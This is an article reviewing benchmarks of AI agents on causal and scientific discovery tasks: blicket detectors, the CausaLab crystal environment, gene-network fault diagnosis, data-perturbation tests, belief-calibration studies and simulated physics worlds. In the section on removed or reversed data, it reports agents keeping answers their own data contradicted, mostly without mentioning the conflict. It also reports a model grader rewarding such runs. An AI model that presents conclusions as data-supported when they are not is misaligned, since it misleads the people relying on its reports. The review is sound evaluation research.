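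The researchers conclude that some models approach human accuracy but often explore less efficiently. For GPT-5, the difference in efficiency depends on which humans it is compared with. Six "top" adults needed 8.5 tests, fewer than GPT-5's 10.4, but the researchers chose those six from the people who got everything right, which guaranteed their perfect accuracy. The average successful adult needed slightly more tests than GPT-5. DeepSeek-reasoner and o4-mini used the fewest tests when they succeeded, but they succeeded in at most a third of trials.

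All of them used more tests than the task requires. Thirty-two equally likely hypotheses are five bits of uncertainty, so an ideal experimenter would need about five tests on average. But the adults chose between the two rules only after testing, so they may have used some of the extra tests to rule out other rules, as the children may have done with their repeated tests.

The researchers also paired each member of two further groups of adults, both as large as the first, with an explorer. Observers watched the explorer's tests and results. Proposers suggested their own tests but then saw the results of the explorer's tests. Under the all-needed rule, 69 per cent of explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of observers and 12 per cent of proposers, the last being no better than picking a pair at random. The researchers take this to mean that planning a test helps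 only if the planner sees its result. Some proposers may also have mistaken the explorer's results for those of their own tests and so reasoned from false data.

The models always chose their own tests, so this comparison cannot show whether doing so helps them. It also cannot show whether a model that fails ran poor tests or misread the results of good ones.

### Poor tests and poor inferences

An earlier study, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), separated these two faults using models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner. It turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step the agent moved one object on or off the machine and saw whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, the agent had to say whether each object was a blicket.

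The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse on the all-needed rule than on the any-one rule. For comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always took the action with the highest expected information gain. It solved every game and needed about the same number of actions for both rules, which fits the symmetry in the table of tests above.

They then gave each model the records that this program had collected, so that the model only had to interpret them. Every model improved on the all-needed rule, but most still made mistakes, so poor choice of tests had been only part of the problem. GPT-4o, which had explored better than the other models, still did worse on the all-needed rule than on the any-one rule when given the program's records. DeepSeek-reasoner had at times explored less efficiently than an agent making random moves, but with the program's records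 it got nearly everything right. Poor exploration may also explain why DeepSeek-reasoner solved all of the any-one trials but only a third of the all-needed trials in 2026, although the model sold under that name may have changed by then.

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment with ambiguous evidence. They first showed the model a machine whose behaviour pointed to one of the rules, then showed it new objects on the same machine, with results that fitted either rule. Four-year-olds in the original experiment applied what they had learned about the machine to the new objects. Most of the models, like the adults, leaned towards the any-one rule even after evidence for the other rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models acquired this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. They reduced the bias with a scaffold that had the model list and eliminate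 hypotheses. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes another scaffold for the same task.

An agent can in principle learn to experiment from records of others' actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to imitate an expert in simulated systems of five variables. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. In the tests, E depended on D more than on anything else, and the network still found the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. It had to intervene during the test and could not have done so well by observation alone. They also found that a language model with 70 billion parameters could generalize a strategy of experimenting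 from a few worked examples with explanations.

However, the expert followed a fixed procedure. It changed every variable once or, in a version with ten variables, every variable that a cue marked as relevant. A network can copy this procedure without using the result of one test to choose the next.

### The crystal laboratory

CausaLab, a test environment built by Yang and colleagues (May 2026), also tests whether an agent can work out how strongly one variable affects another, which tasks with only an on-or-off light cannot show. Each task uses a randomly generated structural causal model with three to seven variables. One variable is a crystal's resonance frequency, and the others are properties such as temperature or pH. The agent knows the variables' names and whether the equations are linear or quadratic, but not which variable affects which or by how much.

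In the main experiments, the agent starts with two records of earlier measurements. It may then make up to $4(k-1)$ interventions on a first crystal, where $k$ is the number of variables. This allows 12 interventions for four variables and 20 for six. Each intervention adjusts one property, and the agent then sees new values for all of them. Once it moves on to the second crystal, it cannot return to the first. It can read the second crystal's properties but has to calculate its frequency.

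At every step the agent also fills in a form with its notes, its data so far, its current hypothesis and its next experiment. The hypothesis is a list of arrows, an equation for the frequency and a number for each coefficient. A program converts this into a graph and compares it with the true one. If an entry does not follow the format, the software prompts the agent again, up to twice.

A small example shows what an intervention can reveal. Let radiation $R$ affect temperature $T$, and let temperature and conductivity $C$ affect frequency $F$:

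$$T = b_T + 3R, \qquad F = 20 + 2T + C$$

The term $b_T$ is the temperature's baseline, which differs from crystal to crystal and is all that the temperature control sets. Suppose that $b_T$ starts at 10 and that every setting stays as the agent leaves it:

| | Radiation | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 22 | 5 | 69 |
| Radiation baseline set to 6 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 81 |
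| Temperature baseline set to 15 | 6 | 33 | 5 | 91 |
| Conductivity baseline set to 8 | 6 | 33 | 8 | 94 |

The first intervention raises radiation by 2, temperature by 6 and frequency by 12. Radiation therefore affects temperature, but it could affect frequency directly, through temperature, or both. The second intervention raises temperature by 5 and frequency by 10 with radiation unchanged, so frequency rises by 2 for each degree. The 6-degree rise in the first intervention therefore accounts for the whole increase of 12 in frequency, so radiation has no direct effect on it. The third intervention shows that conductivity has a coefficient of 1, and subtraction then gives the constant, 20.

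If the second crystal has a radiation of 2, a temperature of 30 and a conductivity of 12, its frequency is $20 + 60 + 12 = 92$. This calculation does not use the arrow from radiation to temperature, because the agent can read the second crystal's temperature directly.

### Right answers from a third of the graph

This feature of the task explains much of the gap between prediction and mechanism recovery, the match between the agent's stated explanation and the true mechanism. Yang and colleagues score the graph with a measure called F1. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's arrows that are true, and recall, $R$, is the share of the true arrows that the agent lists. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

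$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the example, an agent that fits an equation to the records and lists only the two arrows into frequency will predict every new crystal's frequency correctly. Its list of arrows will have a precision of 1, a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8.

GPT-5.2-high did something similar on crystals with six variables, which explains how it could predict 92 per cent of the frequencies from 20 records alone despite an F1 of only 0.47. It listed about a third of the arrows, all of them correct (precision 1.00, recall 0.32), so the low F1 comes from omissions and does not show that the agent believed in a wrong mechanism. The arrows into frequency and their coefficients scored 1.00. With five records and 20 interventions, precision fell to 0.89 and recall rose to 0.78, which raised F1 to 0.80. Prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent, a difference of six crystals out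 of 50.

An agent with the two-arrow graph can predict the frequency of any crystal whose properties it can read, but the missing arrows keep it from predicting what would happen if someone raised the radiation. In the example, raising radiation by 1 raises temperature by 3 and frequency by 6, whereas the graph predicts no change in frequency.

With two records and the full allowance of interventions, both scores fall as the crystals get more complicated:

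| Variables | GPT-5-mini, correct | GPT-5-mini, F1 | GPT-5.2-high, correct | GPT-5.2-high, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0.89 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.79 | 94% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.70 | 92% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 24% | 0.63 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 7 | 16% | 0.52 | 64% | 0.75 |

One set of results casts some doubt on the graph scores. Yang and colleagues describe intervention without any prior records as weak for both prediction and graph recovery. That is true of GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5.2-high predicted 98 to 100 per cent of four-variable crystals this way, while the F1 for its stated arrows into frequency was between 0.24 and 0.33. An agent can hardly get nearly every frequency right with the wrong equation. The agent probably often left the hypothesis on the form incomplete or out of date and calculated from a different one. In that condition at least, a low F1 may mean that the agent failed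 to write the mechanism down.

### Supplied experiments and unused ones

The ready-made interventions raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable crystals to 90 per cent and left few possible graphs, but F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73. On six-variable crystals, correct predictions rose from 24 to 44 per cent, while F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Yang and colleagues conclude that supplied interventions work like better observations. They help the agent fit the frequency equation but do not replace what it learns about the graph from experiments it chooses.

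The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin, because both falls in F1 are small and could be chance. The gain of 21 correct answers out of 50 on the four-variable crystals is much too large to be chance, and it suggests that GPT-5-mini's choice of experiments had been limiting its predictions. GX-Chen and colleagues found the same when they gave good records to older models. The adults who only watched at the nexiom machine did worse than the explorers, but they watched tests run by ordinary participants, which nobody had selected for quality.

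GPT-5-mini left roughly 6 of its 12 allowed interventions unused with four variables and 8 of 16 with five. Raising the limit made little difference. With three records and a limit of between 3 and 24 interventions, it predicted 58 to 66 per cent of four-variable crystals, and its F1 stayed between 0.72 and 0.73.

Successful runs stopped just as early, so the failed runs differed mostly in ending with a hypothesis that the agent's own data contradicted. In the worked example, an agent might see frequency rise by 12 after the first intervention and conclude that radiation drives it directly, at 6 per unit, with no role for temperature. The second intervention refutes this, because frequency rises by 10 while radiation stays the same. An agent that keeps its first hypothesis anyway has committed prematurely, and checking the arithmetic against its existing data would help it more than running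 another experiment.

The consistency check that raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable crystals to 60 per cent is therefore an easy but partial remedy. GPT-5.2-high predicted 94 per cent of the same crystals without it. A wrong hypothesis can also pass the check if the data fit more than one graph. Yang and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 graphs still possible after GPT-5.2-high's own interventions on four-variable crystals. The model usually named the right one, so it was either using information not included in the count, such as the exact size of each change, or guessing well.

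### What invented systems test

An agent asked whether smoking causes cancer can answer from its training data. To prevent this, researchers invent causal systems. CausaLab generates a new causal graph for every task, so a model can't have memorized facts about its crystals. The properties have familiar names, though, and a model that expects temperature to affect conductivity, for example, may infer a causal link that isn't in the graph. The nexiom machine protects less against recall because it is the blicket detector puzzle under a new name. The training data of any recent model probably include decades of papers about that puzzle.

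An invented system can go wrong only in ways its designers chose. In the basic version of CausaLab, every reading follows exactly from the equations, so a few records can be enough to work out the frequency. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on four-variable crystals with a hidden disturbance that changed at random after each intervention and shifted some of the measurements. When the disturbance did not act on frequency, accuracy was 40 to 54 per cent, close to the original 48 per cent, but F1 fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. When it could also shift frequency directly, accuracy fell to between 26 and 40 per cent.

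Quadratic equations caused a different kind of failure. On the same four-variable graphs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48 to 24 per cent, although F1 for the arrows fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. The score for the coefficients in the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The agent often identified which variables affected which, but not by how much. GPT-5.2-high had the opposite problem when it had only records to work from.

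Even in these harder versions, the agent has the full list of properties it can measure, knows the form of the equations and knows that no variable affects itself through a loop. The controls always work, and the agent never has to decide what is worth measuring. A chemist whose crystal doesn't match the prediction has to consider whether the thermometer is faulty or whether an unrecorded factor, such as the room's humidity, matters, but no intervention in CausaLab can raise either possibility.

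## Tests of whether agents use the evidence they have

Failed runs in CausaLab mostly ended with a hypothesis that the agent's own data contradicted, but the scores don't show why. The agent may have misread the decisive result, forgotten it, or never worked out what its hypothesis implied. To find out which, researchers need to either know what every possible experiment would have shown or change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes.

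Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. They built artificial gene networks, hid one fault in each, and had seven language models look for it. They note that earlier audits had found ignored evidence in most agents' traces, but that nobody could locate the source of the problem without knowing the truth about the system being studied.

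### Repairing a network without finding the fault

Each network has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on the genes, and three outputs. In a faulty network, one gene is stuck high or low, or one signal is always on, which pushes at least one output outside its healthy range. All the names are invented, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help. The agent can block a gene, turn it down, boost it to its maximum or activate a signal, and then it sees the three outputs. It has 31 actions, enough to test every gene once with a few left over.

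The agent then submits a diagnosis, naming the faulty part and the type of fault. It may attempt a rescue, an intervention meant to bring the outputs back to normal, only after submitting the diagnosis. Otherwise, it could try rescues until one worked and then infer the diagnosis from it.

These are the scores on the 20 networks of medium difficulty, with half credit for naming the right part but the wrong type of fault:

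| | Rescue | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
| No intervention | 15% | – |

Every model rescued more networks than it diagnosed, although for the weakest models the gap could be due to chance. The diagnosis scores are also imprecise because there were only 20 networks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus's score runs from about 31 to 79 per cent.

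The simple program's 70 per cent shows that a rescue takes little understanding. An invented example with two genes shows why. Suppose that gene X suppresses gene Y, and that Y raises an output whose healthy value is 0.5. The output now reads 0.8, which could mean that X is stuck low or that Y is stuck high:

| Experiment | Output if X is stuck low | Output if Y is stuck high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
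| Block Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block X | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Boost X | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Blocking Y restores normal output whichever fault is present, so an agent can repair this network without knowing which fault it has. It can find the repair while exploring, because its experiments act on the faulty network. Only boosting X distinguishes the two faults.

*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the test environment, reproduces a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 blocked genes in groups of five, narrowed the search to single genes, and after 21 experiments diagnosed gene G012 as stuck high. Blocking G012 then restored every output, but the actual fault was that a different gene, G018, was stuck low.

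The table uses rescue scores that were corrected after a reviewer noticed that the scoring software counted outputs that had been healthy all along, so doing nothing could earn two thirds of the marks. Doing nothing still earns 15 per cent, because in three of the networks the abnormal output is so close to the healthy range that noise alone can move it inside. According to a note added to *LUCA* in November 2026, later fixes to the environment also affect some of that paper's results, so the exact figures may change.

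### Looking for the cause of the wrong diagnoses

Gogleva and colleagues tested the possible explanations one at a time, using 420 sessions in which the seven models each worked on 60 networks at three difficulty levels.

The models differed greatly in how much they explored, from an average of 7.4 experiments per session for GPT-4o to 24.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and those that explored more also tended to diagnose better. But this relationship disappeared within each model's own sessions. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median had a diagnosis rate of 26 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for those with fewer. This comparison would miss a real benefit if agents experiment for longer on the networks they find hardest. Opus and Sonnet tested every gene in every session and often got the diagnosis wrong, so failure to test the faulty gene can't explain their errors.

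The next possibility was that the experiments couldn't have identified the fault. Because the researchers knew each network's wiring, they could simulate every fault and every intervention, including those the agent never tried. They looked for alternative faults that would produce nearly the same initial outputs as the true one. Of the 60 networks, 14 had no such alternatives, 39 had only alternatives that available experiments could rule out, and 7 had at least one that no experiment could distinguish from the true fault. Diagnosis was about as accurate where there were no alternatives (31 per cent) as where experiments could rule them all out (30 per cent).

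This shows that someone who knew the wiring could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. The agents had to learn the wiring from the same few experiments, which is much harder, and *LUCA* acknowledges that several different networks can fit the same readings. A program that had the equation for how genes respond, but not the wiring, diagnosed only 10 per cent of the medium networks. Opus's score of 55 per cent is therefore better evidence of what an agent can achieve than the 53 out of 60.

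The researchers then examined the agents' choice of experiments on the 43 networks where at least one alternative could be ruled out. Of the 6,596 experiments that agents ran before submitting a diagnosis, 24.1 per cent clearly discriminated between the true fault and an alternative. Random choice would have given 19.2 per cent. The agents' preference for these experiments, which would have helped them most, was too consistent across networks to be chance, but it was small.

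Yet in 91 per cent of sessions on these networks, the agent got at least one discriminating result before it submitted a diagnosis. Only 30 per cent of those diagnoses were correct. The result should have been easy to interpret, because it nearly always came from changing a single gene or signal. It usually came early enough to use, since agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing one.

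The 91 per cent figure overstates how often agents could have settled the question. A session counts towards it if the agent obtained evidence against just one alternative, but networks with alternatives have 2.3 on average. An agent could use that evidence well and still choose wrongly among the rest.

In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three different ways, in its fifth, sixth and seventh experiments. Each time, the result was closer to the output expected from the true fault than to the output expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, diagnosed G008 anyway, and then rescued the network.

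The researchers present this as a case of an agent that had the evidence but concluded against it. Their appendix shows that the agent weighed a run of weak evidence badly, but also that it failed to run a decisive test in time. Its experiments on single genes or signals before the diagnosis all weakly favoured the true fault, but none met the researchers' standard for a discriminating result. Four available experiments would have been decisive, and the agent ran one of them immediately after submitting its diagnosis. The output was 0.60, whereas the predicted output for a fault in G008 was 0.79.

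Faults in the signals provide a clearer example of unused evidence. A signal that is always on can look just like a gene stuck high. An agent can check by activating the signal, which should change nothing if it is already on. In *LUCA*, agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions where a signal was the true cause. Only one session earned any credit for its diagnosis, half credit for naming the right signal with the wrong type of fault. An agent doesn't need to know the wiring to understand the purpose of this test, but some agents may have activated the signals as part of a routine sweep without considering them as possible causes.

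### Reading a result and knowing what to expect

To find out why the evidence made so little difference, Gogleva and colleagues took the experiment log from one real session on each of the 43 networks and cut it off just before the diagnosis. They questioned all seven models about these logs, giving less help each time. The easiest questions showed only one result.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
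|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults, and the output each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The full log, two possible faults, and the outputs each fault predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full log and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full log only | 37–77% |

The models had little trouble finding the decisive experiment in a long log when they were told what results each fault would produce. Without those predictions, every model did much worse. Guessing between two faults would be right half the time, so the drop is larger than it looks. DeepSeek V3, at 51 per cent, and Qwen 3.5, at 53 per cent, did about as well as guessing. The drop was the same size when the test used logs from another model's sessions.

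The agents don't work out the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. An agent that suspects G008 but can't predict how a fault there would change the outputs has no likelihood to use, so it can't recognize a result that refutes its hypothesis.

It is less clear how much of this is due to weak reasoning by the models. To derive the predictions, a model has to reconstruct enough of a 20-gene network from about 22 experiments to simulate a fault in it, and the log may not always contain enough information for that. The models also had to answer in a single turn of at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which is very little room for such a calculation. In one result that doesn't fit the pattern, Qwen 3.5 identified the fault in 77 per cent of cases when it had only the log, but in 53 per cent when it had to choose between two named faults, which should have been easier. It may have found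 the fault without comparing predictions.

Better records helped the weaker models, as they had in the causal tasks. GPT-4o diagnosed 9 per cent of these networks when it ran its own experiments and 37 per cent when it used the supplied logs, nearly all of which came from sessions by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus scored 58 per cent both ways.

The models also had trouble recognising inconclusive results. In 43 further questions, the outputs predicted for the two faults differed by less than the noise, so the correct answer was that the result was inconclusive. The models gave that answer 30 to 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose predicted output was slightly closer to the result. When the researchers assigned the models a current hypothesis, the models abandoned it over such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

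Agents that tested the true cause in both directions, raising it in one experiment and lowering it in another, diagnosed it correctly 71 per cent of the time. Those that tested it in only one direction were right 4 per cent of the time, and those that never tested it were never right. The same order held for all seven models.

Testing a gene both ways plausibly helps because the contrast between the two results can point to the fault. In the two-gene example, if X is stuck low, blocking it does nothing but boosting it repairs the network. But the causation could also run the other way. Testing all 20 genes in both directions one at a time would take 40 experiments, more than the budget allows, so an agent has to choose which genes to test twice. It will naturally choose the ones it already suspects, and an agent that suspects the right gene is more likely to name it. The researchers acknowledge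 this. An experiment could separate the two explanations by requiring a random subset of agents to test their suspects both ways.

### Removing or reversing the data

In real science, unlike in these invented networks, an agent usually knows a lot about the subject already and can rely on that knowledge instead of the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data while keeping the question the same.

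Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a set of biology questions based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. The agent receives the study's data files and can run code on them. For each question, Zhang and Li made three further versions of the files. In the first, they made only harmless changes, such as reordering the cells. In the second, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In the third, they changed the evidence to support a different answer, for example by swapping the readings of two genes. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm which answer each version supported.

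Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When the evidence was missing, their answers earned 77 per cent of the available credit. In about a third of these runs the agent said that the data couldn't support an answer, and in 84 per cent of those it gave the original answer anyway. When the data pointed to a different option, agents chose it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

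One question was about which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a study of the hamstring tendon. Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it as "the only option left".

To measure how much accuracy depends on the data, Zhang and Li use a stricter score called evidence-grounded accuracy. A correct answer counts only if the same agent also changes its answer or says the data are inconclusive when the evidence is missing, and switches to the option the data now support when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents' score fell from 95 per cent for ordinary accuracy to 41 per cent on this measure. Haiku, the least accurate of the three by ordinary accuracy, scored highest at 56 per cent, partly because it often changed its answer without mentioning that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li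 required an explicit statement in the missing-evidence check, every agent in the study, including those running on OpenAI's models, scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

An agent can have good reason to answer from prior knowledge rather than from the data it is given. Zhang and Li moved the readings for RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 reported that the column looked mislabelled and said it had answered "from known biology, not from the RHO data". A biologist would also suspect a labelling error first, and the established evidence about rods should outweigh one odd file. Sonnet was open about what it had done, but it gets no credit for this in the 41 per cent figure.

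Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point out that some of the reversals were biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and that agents followed these only slightly more often (67 per cent). Finally, they argue that the agents were selective, treating readings as errors only when they contradicted the expected answer. The first point is the most convincing. An agent may have good reason to overrule its data, but a reader who isn't told will assume that the data support the conclusion.

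The missing-evidence test is open to a different objection, which is that an agent can sometimes justify the original answer without the deleted data. Some questions are about what a published study found or used, and deleting a gene from a file doesn't change the answer. An agent can also reason soundly by elimination. In the tendon question, the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out without a measurement of PECAM1. The answer format contributed too, because many agents had noticed the problem but had no option for reporting it. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57 per cent of the runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. Credit for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent.

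To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents scored as follows:

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could clearly analyse the data, since they were almost as accurate when codes replaced the names, and they nearly always followed the reversed evidence when they had no expectations about it. Prior knowledge therefore probably explains most of their resistance. The resistance may still have been reasonable, because the codes also removed any reason to find the data suspicious.

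The agents in the two studies therefore failed for different reasons. In the gene networks, memory did not help, and the agents struggled to work out what each hypothesis predicted. In the cell data, the prediction was usually simple, such as which gene should be most active in a given cell type, but the agents often preferred what they already knew to the evidence. A scaffold that computes predictions for the agent would address only the first problem.

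Zhang and Li also found that the usual ways of scoring agents can reward the wrong behaviour. They had a language model grade the agent's work using the original answer key and the agent's trace. When the grader compared a run that followed the reversed data with one that ignored them, it scored the one that ignored them higher nearly nine times in ten. Telling the grader to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support mostly corrected this.

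### How far each piece of evidence moves a belief

An agent can reach the right hypothesis while reacting far too strongly or too weakly to each result, so its final answer doesn't show how well it used the evidence. These errors will matter when it has to decide whether it has seen enough. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured models' beliefs after each new piece of evidence. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The models only received evidence and did not choose any experiments.

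In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. The researchers took the probability that it gave to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate after $t$ flips with $n_h$ heads:

$$\hat{\theta}_t = \frac{1 + n_h}{2 + t}$$

If 15 of 20 flips are heads, for example, the estimate should be 16/22, or about 0.73. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, and those of the larger models often moved much too far towards 0 or 1.

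The question may partly explain the larger models' error. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction for any single flip is heads. A model's probability of 0.98 for "heads" may therefore reflect its confidence that heads is the best answer, rather than an estimate of how often the coin lands heads.

Samanta and colleagues used film ratings to test separately whether a model could work out a hidden fact and whether it could use it. The model saw 50 ratings by one user, judged which of four types of user this was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. They measured how far its probabilities were from the correct ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for the greatest possible difference. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. Some error was unavoidable because the correct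 probabilities came from more detailed information than the models had. The largest model may also have put nearly all its probability on one rating, as with the coin.

In a medical task, models read messages from simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated or played down their symptoms. As the messages accumulated, the strongest models came to assign a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors in judging the case's urgency stayed roughly level. When the researchers added a model's own conclusion about the patient to the question, several of the medium-sized and larger models judged urgency better. The models that read the gene-network logs also did better when given an intermediate step, but here the models had already worked out the step themselves and didn't use it until prompted.

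Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, ran a similar test with current models and real biological data. Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments. After each result, the model states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers measured each change in belief on the log-odds scale:

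$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the stated probability after $k$ results. The number $\beta$ summarises how these changes compare with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. If $\beta$ is 1, the changes are the right size on average. If it is below 1, they are too large, and multiplying them by $\beta$ would correct them. For example, if a model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 goes from 50 to 80 per cent, it raises the odds from 1 to 4. Halving the change on the log scale gives odds of 2, so the model should have stopped at 67 per cent.

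Every model's estimated $\beta$ was below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher but still overreacted. Both ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50 per cent every time, partly because they started out too sceptical. Half of the hypotheses were true by design, which the models weren't told in the main test. This initial scepticism can't explain the overreaction, because $\beta$ doesn't depend on the starting belief.

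An agent that overreacts to evidence is likely to stop experimenting too soon. If the model in the example were set to stop once it was 80 per cent sure, it would stop after one result that justified only 67 per cent confidence.

Igoe and colleagues reduced the problem by training Qwen3 on thousands of such cases and rewarding it for accurate probabilities. One version reached a $\beta$ of 0.89, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. Another version made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study, but its $\beta$ was only 0.41 and its answers depended more on the order in which the evidence arrived.

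## Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

Designers of simulated laboratories alter the laws of physics to stop an agent from answering from memory, just as others invent causal systems. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested recall alone by describing 20 classic experiments, such as Coulomb's measurement of the force between two charges, to nine language models and asking for a formula without supplying any data. In 57 per cent of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave a formula that predicted the results accurately. When the researchers changed the laws behind the same experiments, no model succeeded without data.

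Altering a law also makes what the agent has read about it misleading, which was mostly not a problem with the crystals in CausaLab. In a world with altered gravity, for example, the agent has to give up a belief about gravity that would normally be well supported.

Two earlier test environments score more than an agent's final result. DiscoveryWorld, which Jansen and colleagues released in 2024, has 120 scientific tasks in a text-based simulator and scores an agent's explanation separately from task completion. BoxingGym, a 2025 set of ten worlds, has agents explain their findings to a novice model as well as make predictions. Neither environment alters scientific laws, according to a comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

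### Laws of motion in invented universes

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In some worlds, the attraction between particles weakens with distance in an unusual way. Others contain invisible particles, a drift that pushes everything in one direction, or a force that changes over time. They published 11 worlds in May 2026 and kept the rest private.

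The agent's instructions state that the laws may differ from those of our universe, but not how. In each round, the agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and in some worlds it also sets their charges or masses. The simulator returns the positions and velocities, with a small random error added to the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a tool fit its constants to the data. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that computes how particles move.

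Wiemann and colleagues score these two answers separately. They run the function on new particles and divide the mean squared error of the predicted positions by the variance of the true positions. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric written by experts. An attempt passes if the normalized error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9. The error limit is fairly generous, since a squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of almost a third of the standard deviation of the true positions.

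Eleven models attempted each world five times. These are six of them:

| | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five | Mean explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
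| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Wiemann and colleagues summarise this by saying that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds, but that figure allows five attempts per world. The single-attempt figure of about a quarter is a better guide to an agent's usefulness, because a physicist given five conflicting theories would still have to find out which one was right.

### Two sessions in the same world

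In a world called "oscillator", one particle is fixed at the centre and attracts another, then repels it, then attracts it again, in a cycle of four time units. If $p_1$ is the strength of the fixed particle, $p_2$ the mass of the moving one and $r$ the distance between them, the acceleration towards the centre is

$$a(t) = 0.8\,\frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{\cos(\pi t/2)}{r}$$

An agent that measures only at short times will not see the cycle. Suppose that the agent sets $p_1$ and $p_2$ to 1 and releases a particle at rest, 10 units from the centre. The table compares how far it moves inwards under the true law and under a constant attraction of $0.8/r$:

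| Time of measurement | Constant attraction | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0 |

At 0.2 time units, the two predictions differ by less than 1 per cent, which is far too little to detect through the noise. Waiting until 4 time units would distinguish them, because by then a constant attraction should have moved the particle inwards, while the true law returns it to where it started.

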